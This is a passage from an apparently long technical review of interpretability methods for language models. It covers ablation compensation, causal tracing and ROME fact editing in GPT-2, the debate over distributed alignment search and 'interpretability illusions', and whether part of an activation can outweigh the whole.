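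The 2026 study adds a case from another GPT-2 small task, in which the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Earlier researchers had described the first MLP layers as a chain, in which each layer depends on most of those before it. In a pure chain, ablating one layer would make the next less important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating MLP layer 1 alone reduced the score by 0.374 and ablating layer 2 alone reduced it by 0.517, but ablating both reduced it by 1.107, 0.216 more than the sum. Each layer therefore partly compensates for the loss of the other. The earlier researchers had not ablated these layers together.

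### Already active, or switched on by the ablation

Philosophers of causation distinguish two ways an effect can survive the removal of one of its causes. In overdetermination, several causes are present and each is enough to produce the effect, as when two people hold down separate buttons that ring the same bell. In preemption, one cause produces the effect and prevents a backup from doing so, as when a hospital's generator stays off while the mains supply works. Aaron Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that both lead researchers to overlook real causes in neural networks. He classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption.

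Ablating the first cause gives the same result in cases of overdetermination and preemption. To tell them apart, a researcher has to measure what the alternative pathway contributes before and after the ablation. An overdetermining pathway contributes the same amount both times, while a preempted one contributes little until the ablation activates it.

Whether an output is overdetermined also depends on how it is measured. Suppose that two heads each add 3 to the logit difference, and either one is enough for the model to prefer the right name. Ablating one head doesn't change which name the model prefers, so that preference is overdetermined. But it lowers the logit difference by 3 if nothing else changes, because contributions to the logits add up, apart from the effect of normalisation. The logit difference fell by only 5% when the name movers' large contribution was removed, so something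 else in the network must have changed to keep it that high.

That change may come from a part that stops erasing the head's output, as in the example with 0.7x, rather than from a backup switching on. In that case, the head's net contribution was only 0.3x even before the ablation, and the ablation measured it correctly. With preemption, however, the ablation understates what the head was doing in the intact network.

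The measurements from GPT-2 include all of these patterns. L10H2 comes closest to preemption, since its effect was near zero and grew sixfold after the ablation. L10H10 and L10H1 were already active and contributed about 0.11 both before and after. The change in L10H7 was mostly a release from suppression. The Hydra effect is also mixed. The attention layer whose effect grew after the ablation of layer 18 fits preemption, while the response at layer 23 was nearly all reduced erasure. Mueller's classification therefore fits only some of the heads and layers that researchers have called backups.

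McGrath and colleagues ask whether, when compensation occurs, the part responsible for an answer is the one that produced it in the intact network or those that would produce it after an ablation. They suggest that formal theories of actual causation might settle this. These theories have difficulties too, and *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes an anomaly in how a leading theory distinguishes preemption from overdetermination. For a network, the answer depends on the purpose of the question. The name movers explain how GPT-2 small normally arrives at "Mary", but preventing that answer would also require intervening on the heads that respond when the name movers are gone.

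## Facts in language models: where tracing points and where editing works

The parts of a model that normally produce an answer can differ from the parts a researcher must change to prevent it. This difference matters to developers who want to correct a wrong or outdated fact without retraining the model. In 2022, researchers looked for the layer that seemed to store a fact and rewrote the fact there, with apparent success. A year later, another group found that the layer where a fact was located did little to predict where editing it would work.

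### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in downtown" and "Seattle". They wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, recalls the object. Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save the state of the residual stream at every token after every layer.
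2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary embeddings. The model loses much of its information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back the clean state at one token and one layer. The later layers then run as usual.

The denoising effect of that state is the rise in probability from the second run to the third. Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps where restoring a state raises the probability.

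Across 1,000 factual statements that the model completed correctly, the right answer had an average probability of about 27% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring late-layer states at the last token of the prompt raised this probability, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them. Surprisingly, restoring middle-layer states at the last token of the subject (the "le" of "Needle"), several words before the answer, also raised it. Restoring only the state after layer 15 at that token recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the total effect.

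Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of the MLP and attention layers separately, ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single MLP layer had almost no effect. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

Denoising alone cannot show which layers produce the effect, so Meng and colleagues repeated the restorations with the MLP outputs at the subject token frozen at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring higher layers helped about as much as before. The effect of the early states therefore seems to depend on the middle MLP layers. Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers take in a representation of the subject and add the subject's properties to the residual stream, and that attention in later layers copies the relevant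 property to the end of the prompt.

### The rank-one edit

To test this proposal, Meng and colleagues changed the weights of one middle MLP layer. The last step in such a layer multiplies the activations of its neurons, k, by a matrix W to give the output Wk. They treated W as a memory in which k is the key for a subject and Wk is the value stored under it. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), can move the Space Needle to Paris as follows:

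1. Find the key k\*, which is the average of the neuron activations at the subject's last token when different short texts come before it.
2. Search for a value v\* that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Replace W with

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*, so the subject's key now returns the new value. The matrix C summarises the keys the layer normally receives, and including it minimises the disturbance to other memories.

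"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tests ROME on 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a dataset it introduces. After the edit, the new answer was more probable than the old one for essentially all the original prompts and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, the model still preferred it in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit.

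Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at every combination of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and they generalized best to paraphrases around layer 18, close to the site that tracing had found. Tracing changes activations and ROME changes weights, so their agreement seemed to confirm the finding. Meng and colleagues concluded that they understood "not only *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*".

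Successful edits are weaker evidence of where a model stores a fact than they appear. The search for v\* finds whatever output produces the new answer, so its success reveals little about what the layer contained before. Restoring one MLP layer's normal output had almost no effect, whereas rewriting one layer changed the answer. This suggests that an edited layer has an influence that no single layer normally has. Meng and colleagues themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit in one layer cannot show that the model stores the fact there.

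### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

The 2022 comparison averaged over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues asked whether the agreement holds for individual facts. If tracing shows where a model stores each fact, an edit at layer 6 should work better for facts with a large tracing effect at that layer.

They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that it completed correctly. They applied ROME at nine different layers and measured success as a share of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability:

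(probability after the edit − probability before) / (1 − probability before).

They measured tracing as the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored five neighbouring MLP layers.

Earlier editing methods had worked well on layers 4 to 9 of GPT-J, but for many facts the tracing effect peaked in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. Across all layers, the tracing effect explained 1.6% of the variance in edit success, the choice of layer explained 94.7%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

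The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, but nearly all of that variance must come from the difference between the last layer and the others, because average success was above 96% at every layer except the last. Success at those other layers was so close to its maximum that tracing had little left to predict. This is probably not the only reason tracing added so little, though. On paraphrases, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and tracing still added just 2.4 points.

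Hase and colleagues found similar results with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. They also tried zero ablation, which removes the MLP outputs instead of restoring them as tracing does, and it predicted edit success no better.

### Five versions of the editing task

Tracing raises the probability of the right answer on a noised input, while ROME raises the probability of a wrong answer on an ordinary input. To test whether this mismatch was the problem, Hase and colleagues tried four more editing tasks. They used ROME; MEMIT, a related method that spreads the change over several layers; and fine-tuning of either one or five layers, with a limit on how far each weight could move.

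The table uses one of their prompts, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The last column gives the largest increase in explained variance, across the four methods, when tracing results were added to the choice of layer as a predictor.

| Task | Goal of the edit | Subject | Added by tracing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Raise "Sweden" | normal | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Raise the answer that the model gives when the subject is noised | normal | 1.5 |
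| Fact erasure | Lower "Spain" | normal | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Raise "Spain" | normal | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Raise "Spain" | noised | 3.2 |

The fact erasure result undermines the original plan the most, because knowing where a model stores a fact should help with deleting it.

Only fact forcing showed a modest relation between tracing results and editing success, and only with fine-tuning. Tracing alone explained about 10% of the variance in editing success, but most of this overlapped with the effect of the layer. Fact amplification has the same goal as fact forcing and differs only in its input, so Hase and colleagues attribute the relation to the noise in fact forcing's input. Both tracing and fact forcing measure how well a layer can raise the probability of the right answer when the subject is corrupted. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked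 better than using tracing to choose a layer for each fact.

### Why neither result implies the other

A small example shows how tracing and editing can give different results. Suppose two layers each add a number to a score, and the model answers "Seattle" if the score is positive and "Paris" if it is negative. In the corrupted run, both layers add 0.

In the first case, layer 1 adds 4 to the score in the clean run and layer 2 adds nothing. Restoring layer 1 recovers the whole score and restoring layer 2 recovers none, so tracing correctly points to layer 1. But a researcher can edit layer 2 to add −8. The score then becomes −4 and the model answers "Paris", although layer 2 held no information about the Space Needle.

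If both layers instead add 4 in the clean run, they behave like the OR network. Tracing then locates the fact in both layers, but erasing it from layer 1 alone does not change the answer.

A successful restoration therefore shows that, when the rest of the network is corrupted, enough information passes through a state to raise the probability of the answer. A successful edit shows that a layer can influence the output strongly enough to override the other layers' contributions. Many layers may be able to do this, because the residual stream gives every layer a route to the output. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that built up across five or ten others. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a rank-one edit can work by activating a normally dormant pathway.

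Edits need matched controls for the same reason that ablations do. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested edits against such controls for truthfulness rather than individual facts. Earlier researchers had used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in the language model Alpaca-7B and made its answers more truthful by shifting those heads' activations. Wang and Veitch confirmed that this simple shift worked much better on the chosen heads than on 16 random ones.

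Searching for the best possible edit at each location largely removed the advantage. Random sets of heads were then often as effective as the chosen set, and both were nearly as effective as fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were as effective as the larger edits. The chosen heads had seemed special partly because the simple shift suited them. ROME also searches for its value v\*, so its success at one layer is weak evidence that the layer is special without the same search at other layers.

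### What tracing can still show

The best defence of tracing, which Hase and colleagues themselves make, is that it measures where a model carries information while processing a prompt, and that measurement can be correct even if it gives no guidance on where to edit. Tracing also drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues' negative result concerns the choice of layer. They did not test whether tracing predicts the best token for each fact.

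Researchers can use tracing without assuming anything about storage. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025), for example, describes copying activations from an edited model into the original to find which parts cause errors about other subjects.

If tracing and editing answer different questions, as this defence holds, a successful edit cannot confirm a trace, and the main argument of 2022 fails. The only evidence left is the tracing results themselves, which have the usual limits of denoising and the risk that noise creates off-distribution states. Meng and colleagues did check other kinds of noise, including noise matched to the average and spread of real embeddings, and found effects that were smaller but still large enough to trace.

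Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that an intervention supports a claim about what happens under the tested conditions, and that a claim about a unique location needs evidence that rules out the alternatives. For the claim that a particular layer stores a fact, this would mean showing at least four things:

- The layer adds the fact. Patching its output into another run should produce the object, while patching its input with the layer itself disabled should not.
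- The fact depends on the layer's weights. Undoing a specific part of them should remove the fact under every phrasing, along with conclusions that depend on it, and spare other facts about the subject.
- The location matters. An equally large and equally well-chosen change in another layer should not remove the fact.
- No other layer supplies the fact, either before the removal or in response to it.

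Neither Meng and colleagues nor Hase and colleagues ran all these tests. The experiment with frozen MLP outputs comes closest to the first test, but it involves a band of layers rather than a single layer. If a model builds up a fact over ten layers, no single layer stores it, and the tests should apply to the whole band.

### Tracing and editing in later research

The site that Meng and colleagues found also appears in newer models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) traced facts in two ordinary language models and two diffusion models, which fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In all four, early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token had a large effect. Edits to the diffusion models also worked best at that token, but the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with those found by tracing, so Park and Jo chose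 the layers by testing edits directly.

Other researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026), a paper on a new editing method, does so even though it acknowledges that the selected MLP weights "do not store facts in isolation".

The traced layer can also change with the wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) tried three prompts about the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, and the trace in GPT-2 XL pointed to layers 12, 16 and 20. These examples are hand-picked, so they show only that such shifts occur. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found a more systematic difference for general rules. Formulas and verbal descriptions peaked in earlier layers, while specific instances of the same rules peaked in middle layers.

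An edited fact may pass through the network differently from the original. When Benz and colleagues projected GPT-2 XL's intermediate states onto its vocabulary, words related to Elon Musk's birthplace, South Africa, first appeared among the top ten at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was the top word by layer 24. This is a single example, but it suggests that the edit added a strong new signal without replacing the old fact in its usual place.

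In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) compared the contributions of layers before and after successful edits by four methods. Middle and late attention layers did most to promote the new answer, while attention and MLP layers together suppressed the old one. This is consistent with the 2022 account, in which later attention copies what the MLP layers recall, and it shows that the layers that deliver the new answer can differ from the layer a researcher edits.

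Edits also fail to spread to facts that depend on them. For example, an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris should also place it in France. Cao and colleagues tested such consequences with 120 edits of well-known facts in GPT-2 XL. ROME scored 0.96 on the edited facts but only 0.22 and 0.00 on two kinds of question that combine the edited fact with another fact. It scored 0.53 when the question used another name for the subject, and 0.27 on keeping the subject's other facts unchanged.

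Newer methods have similar difficulties. In a test of 100 edits, *SUIT* (2025) reports that three editing methods scored 0.19 to 0.26 on facts that follow logically from the edit, a category that *ChainEdit* (2025) calls the most challenging. All three scored zero on the harder of the two tests that combine facts.

These failures suggest that many edits change the model's answers to a type of prompt without changing everything the model stores about the fact. A model may store related facts separately, so the failures do not prove that the edit was in the wrong place. Meng and colleagues noted that changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" leaves "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" unchanged, so the reversed sentence requires a second edit.

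An edit can also cause unwanted changes to facts that have no obvious connection with it. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes effects on other facts about the same subject from effects on seemingly unrelated facts that the model represents in a similar way. Tests limited to the same subject can miss the second kind.

In extreme cases, one edit damages the whole model. Benz and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL place China in Antarctica, using a prompt that began with "China". The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose about fiftyfold. The denominator in the ROME formula was about a thousand times outside its usual range, and the change to the weights was correspondingly large. If the old answer disappears after an edit like this, the cause may be general damage.

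## A direction that changes the answer more than the layer containing it

Patching only part of an activation can give a layer an influence it normally lacks, just as a rank-one edit can. In GPT-2 small, copying the whole activation of one MLP layer hardly affected the model's answer, but copying a single direction within that activation cut the model's preference for the right name by almost half. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether the model uses such a direction or the patch creates it.

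### Learning a direction from the output

Suppose that a layer's activation is h in the run a researcher wants to change and h′ in a source run on another input. For a direction v of length 1, the dot product v·h measures how much of v the activation contains. Patching along v replaces h with

h + (v·h′ − v·h)v.

This sets the amount of v to its value in the source run and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged.

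There are infinitely many directions, so researchers need a way to search for v. In 2023 Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns v from the model's output. DAS builds on causal abstraction, the theory behind the swapping test that Méloux and colleagues applied to their small networks. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if changing any of the algorithm's variables has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding part of the network.

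A simple algorithm for the name-prediction task has one intermediate variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second, and it outputs the name in the other position. If the sentence mentions Mary and then John, and John is repeated, the algorithm outputs "Mary". If the variable is instead set to the value it would have with the two names in the opposite order, the algorithm outputs "John". DAS adjusts v step by step until patching along v changes the network's output in the same way. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of cases in which the patched network's output matches the algorithm's output after the corresponding change to its variable.

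The search uses only the network's output, so it favours any direction that produces the desired answer, whatever happens inside the network.

### A network with three units

Makelov and colleagues show what can go wrong with a network small enough to check by hand. It turns a number x into three hidden values, x·w₁ with w₁ = (1, 0, 1), and its output is the dot product of these values with w₂ = (0, 2, 1). The hidden values are therefore (x, 0, x), and the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. The network just copies its input, and its three units have different roles:

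- The first unit, h₁, varies with the input but has an output weight of 0. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected.
- The second unit, h₂, has an output weight of 2 but is 0 on every input. They call it dormant.
- The third unit, h₃, carries the input to the output.

Now take an input of 1 and patch in activations from a run with an input of 5, along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected unit with the dormant one:

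1. The amount of v is 1/√2 in the original state (1, 0, 1) and 5/√2 in the source state (5, 0, 5), a difference of 4/√2.
2. Multiplying this difference by v gives (2, 2, 0).
3. The patched state is (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

The output is what the network would give for an input of 5, although the patch did not change h₃. The two runs differ along v only because of h₁, which cannot affect the output. But v has components along both h₁ and h₂, so copying the difference along v also raises h₂ from 0 to 2, and h₂ does affect the output.

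| What the patch copies | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

A researcher who saw only the outputs could not tell v from h₃. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They also prove that a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one has the strongest effect when it contains equal amounts of each, as v does.

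### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this pattern in GPT-2 small's name-prediction circuit. The layer 8 MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads, which pass on the position of the repeated name, and the name movers, which use it. But Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributed little to the task, so any direction for name position that DAS found there would be suspect.

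The MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix W turns their activations into the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of activation space therefore have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues could split any direction exactly into a disconnected part, which W maps to zero, and a connected part perpendicular to it.

They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, and measured how much of the logit difference between the names the patch removed. At 0% the patch has no effect, at 100% it removes the right name's average logit advantage, and above 100% the wrong name tends to have the higher logit. They trained the directions on two sentence templates and tested them on a third, with new names, objects and places. The last column gives the share of cases in which the model switched to the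 wrong name.

| What the patch copied | Logit difference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

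Patching the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name, whereas patching the learned direction removed nearly half of its preference for that name. Most of this effect comes from the combination of the direction's two parts, so neither part reproduces it alone. The disconnected part differs strongly between the two name orders, and the connected part turns that difference into a change in the output, as h₁ and h₂ do in the small network.

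The problem remained when DAS could patch 100 directions at once. The patch then removed 62% of the logit difference, but only 17% after Makelov and colleagues separated the disconnected and connected parts so that one could no longer affect the other.

They also trained DAS on a version of the MLP with random weights, scaled to give outputs of the same size. So that the model would not produce nonsense, they kept the real layer's output and added to it only the change that the patch caused in the random layer's output. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect than the one in the real layer. Finding such a direction is therefore no evidence that the layer has learned anything about name position.

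Makelov and colleagues expect the same result wherever an MLP layer lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The layer's input contains the signal, and some trace of it will usually reach the many dimensions that don't affect W's output. Since that output can point in almost any direction of the residual stream, some activation pattern will produce the signal that the later component responds to. DAS then only has to combine the trace with this pattern. They tested this on two tasks, so their expectation for other cases rests partly on theory.

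### What earned the residual-stream direction acceptance

Makelov and colleagues accepted the direction that DAS found in the residual stream after layer 8. It had a larger effect than the MLP direction, but they also tested it in other ways:

- They removed its disconnected part. No direction in the residual stream is irrelevant to every later component, so they counted as connected the 192 dimensions that the three name movers use to decide where to attend. The effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.
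- They computed, without using DAS, the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity to the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions.
- They checked that the amount of the direction clearly separated sentences with the two name orders.
- They looked for the components that write to the direction. Only the S-inhibition heads contributed differently for the two name orders, which is what the circuit predicts.
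- They examined ordinary web text in which the direction was unusually strong or weak, to see how the name movers behaved there.
- They repeated the search using only some of the S-inhibition heads and found a stable result.

The most informative test checks which components write to the direction. Patching the MLP direction writes to the residual direction, which the MLP layer does not do on ordinary name-prediction sentences. The patch's location also matters, because every update at the last token passes through the residual stream. No earlier signal can bypass a patch there, but signals can bypass a patch in the MLP by travelling through the residual stream.

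These tests relied on already knowing a lot about the circuit. In an unstudied network, a researcher would not know which later heads to use to decide what counts as connected.

### From a patch to a fact edit

Patching an MLP layer along v changes the layer's output by (v·h′ − v·h)Wv. A rank-one edit, which replaces W with W + abᵀ, changes the output by (b·h)a. The two changes are equal if

a = (v·h′ − v·h)Wv and b·h = 1.

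For every such patch there is therefore a rank-one edit with the same effect on the layer's output at that token. The edit is permanent and also applies at other tokens, but Makelov and colleagues found that this made a negligible difference to the answers.

They then used DAS to change facts in GPT-2 XL, for instance to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Patching the learned directions often changed the answer, but patching only their connected parts, or the whole MLP activation, had almost no effect.

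The converse also holds approximately. In layers 20 to 35, ROME edits had nearly the same effect as an intervention along a single direction, and removing the disconnected part of that direction reduced the success score to below 0.001 out of 1. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that does not store the fact, which would explain why Hase and colleagues found that tracing did not predict where edits work. ROME had worked best at layer 18, but the match was close only in later layers, so the evidence is weaker for the layer that researchers would normally edit.

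Makelov and colleagues do not count this against ROME as an editing method, because the purpose of an edit is to change the model.

### Whether the direction is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, replied within months in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information. They make three main objections.

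They first apply the connected-part test to h₃, which everyone agrees carries the signal in the three-unit network. Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along this part raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, or 20% of the effect of patching h₃. The test would therefore wrongly reject h₃.

The 20% figure depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length of 0.45. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and the connected part then gives 1 + 4 = 5, the full effect. But the objection still holds in another form. A network with a single output has only one connected direction, w₂, so h₃ and v have the same connected part and the test cannot distinguish them. At the reduced lengths, v would even do better than h₃, since it keeps 40% of its effect. In GPT-2, the connected parts of different directions can differ, so the test is more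 informative there.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction switched 4.2% of answers, although the model normally gets about 92% right, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They argue that the percentage of logit difference removed can mislead, because lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had already defended the measure. They argued that because four heads write the position signal and three read it, changing one component may not be enough to switch an answer, but three components that each removed half of the preference would.

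Finally, Wu and colleagues object to the experiments on facts because DAS learned each direction from a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only return the source's answer and would probably not work for other facts. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones. This objection does not apply to the name-prediction experiment, which had separate test data.

Wu and colleagues ran DAS on name prediction themselves and got results close to those of Makelov and colleagues. The best direction in the residual stream after layer 8 scored about 70%, and the best in the MLP activations scored 4%. Both groups therefore conclude that the MLP carries little or no usable information about name position. They disagree about whether DAS had suggested otherwise, and the answer depends partly on whether one looks at accuracy or logit difference.

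The choice of coordinates raises a harder problem, which Makelov and colleagues discuss in their own appendix. A researcher can describe the hidden layer of the three-unit network with three other perpendicular directions:

- d₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which is the supposedly illusory v
- d₂ = (−1, 1, −2)/√6
- d₃ = (−1, 1, 1)/√3

In these coordinates, d₁ carries the input to the output, d₂ is disconnected and d₃ is dormant. The unit h₃ is now a mixture of the disconnected and dormant directions. We can't tell from the network's behaviour which description is right, so we have no reason to call v an illusion and h₃ the truth. Wu and colleagues compare this to computing x − x + x, which copies x in two ways.

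Makelov and colleagues agree that the distinction is artificial in the small network. They argue that in GPT-2, coordinates that made the MLP direction look genuine would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. They think this mixture would be a poor unit of explanation because heads and MLP layers generally do such different things.

Patching a whole layer has the same effect in any coordinates, which is a stronger reason to treat GPT-2 differently from the three-unit network. There, patching the whole hidden layer changes the output from 1 to 5, so both descriptions divide up a real effect. In GPT-2, patching the whole MLP activation has an effect of −8%, so the layer as a whole does not pass on the name-position signal.

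The layer could still contain two directions that carry the signal and cancel each other out, with the patch changing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, but they think strong signals are unlikely to cancel so exactly very often. The random-weight experiment supports their view. Wu and colleagues are right that the patched direction shows something about the network, but in this case it seems to show only what a patch at that location can do.

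### When any network fits any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether high accuracy is good evidence that DAS has found something depends on how flexible the search is. DAS looks for directions, so its map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations is linear, which the definition of causal abstraction does not require.

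Sutter and colleagues prove, under fairly weak assumptions, that any network can match any algorithm if the map can take any reversible form. One assumption is that different inputs produce different hidden states. Each state then identifies its input, so a sufficiently flexible map can calculate the algorithm's variables from the state even if the network never calculates them. Another is, roughly, that each possible output has a hidden state that produces it, so the map can always use a state that gives the required answer.

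In practice, Sutter and colleagues used non-linear maps to reach 100% accuracy on the name-prediction task in language models with random weights. They also found matches in the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so the map's complexity may provide some information that the score does not.

The proof does not apply if the map is restricted to linear functions, but this restriction assumes that networks represent concepts as directions, and there is evidence that some concepts take other forms. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because a linear map may miss real structure, a flexible one may itself compute that structure, and no principle determines how much flexibility to allow. They also note that linear maps sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, and suggest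 that these maps too may learn part of the task.

### States that no ordinary input produces

Patching along a direction can also create an off-distribution state. Grant and colleagues, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), found that many common interventions do this. They call such a state harmless if it doesn't affect the claim under test, for example because later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways or dormant behaviour.

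In the three-unit network, every ordinary state has the form (x, 0, x). Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and patching v gives (3, 2, 1), so both patches create off-distribution states. Being off-distribution is therefore not enough to discredit a patch. The state (1, 0, 5) seems harmless because only the disconnected unit is out of line, while (3, 2, 1) activates the dormant unit h₂. But both states give the same output as the ordinary state (5, 0, 5), so distinguishing them this way again depends on treating h₂ as a separate unit.

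Grant and colleagues propose training interventions so that the states they produce stay closer to ordinary states along the directions that affect behaviour. This reduces both harmless and pernicious departures, but they tested it only in a narrow range of simple settings. They have no general method for telling harmless departures from pernicious ones, and they warn that any departure that affects later layers could be pernicious.

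*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses how to detect pernicious departures. It points out that nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason, so researchers have no correct answers to check a detector against.

### Comparing the part with the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares the effect of a learned direction with that of patching the whole state at the same place, which avoids having to decide which pathways are genuine. Whole-state patching involves no training, so its effect shows what the network itself passes on through that place.

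It may seem impossible for part of a state to have a larger effect than all of it. Let Δ = h′ − h be the full change in the state, and let w be the gradient of the output measure, which gives the change in output for a small step in each direction. If the output responds approximately linearly, patching along a direction d of length 1 has the effect

e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ).

These effects add up to w·Δ over a complete set of perpendicular directions, which is the effect of patching the whole state. A single direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the other directions have a combined effect of the opposite sign.

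Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example in two dimensions. Suppose the state changes by Δ = (1, 0) and the gradient is w = (1, 1). Patching the whole state has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the whole state because it also moves the state by 0.354 along the second coordinate. The input did not change that coordinate, so the halfway direction is no better at isolating what changed. The perpendicular direction has a negative effect only because it moves the state by −0.354 along the second coordinate.

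If θ is the angle between Δ and w, the largest possible effect of a single direction, as a multiple of the whole-state effect, is

½(1 + 1/cos θ).

This ratio is 1 when Δ and w point the same way and 1.5 when they are 60° apart, and it grows without limit as the angle approaches 90°. At 90°, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching the halfway direction still does. This is the case Makelov and colleagues described, in which Δ is disconnected and w is dormant.

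In the three-unit network the angle is about 72°, so the most effective direction has 2.08 times the effect of the whole state. With inputs of 1 and 5, this direction would raise the output to about 9.3, although no input in the experiment is larger than 5. The direction v raises the output to exactly 5, as the whole state does, so comparing their effects would not flag v. The same comparison clearly flags the MLP direction in GPT-2, which has an effect of 46.7%, while the whole layer has an effect of −8%.

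The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted also had a larger effect than the layer containing it. It removed 140.7% of the logit difference, while the whole residual stream removed 123.6%. This is a warning sign, but it does not refute their other evidence for the direction, because a direction can be close to the one the model uses and still exaggerate its effect.

### How the training objective creates the excess

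DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable. Training therefore rewards increasing a direction's effect even after it exceeds that of the whole state. To test whether this causes the excess, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS from the same starting directions with different objectives. They used 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

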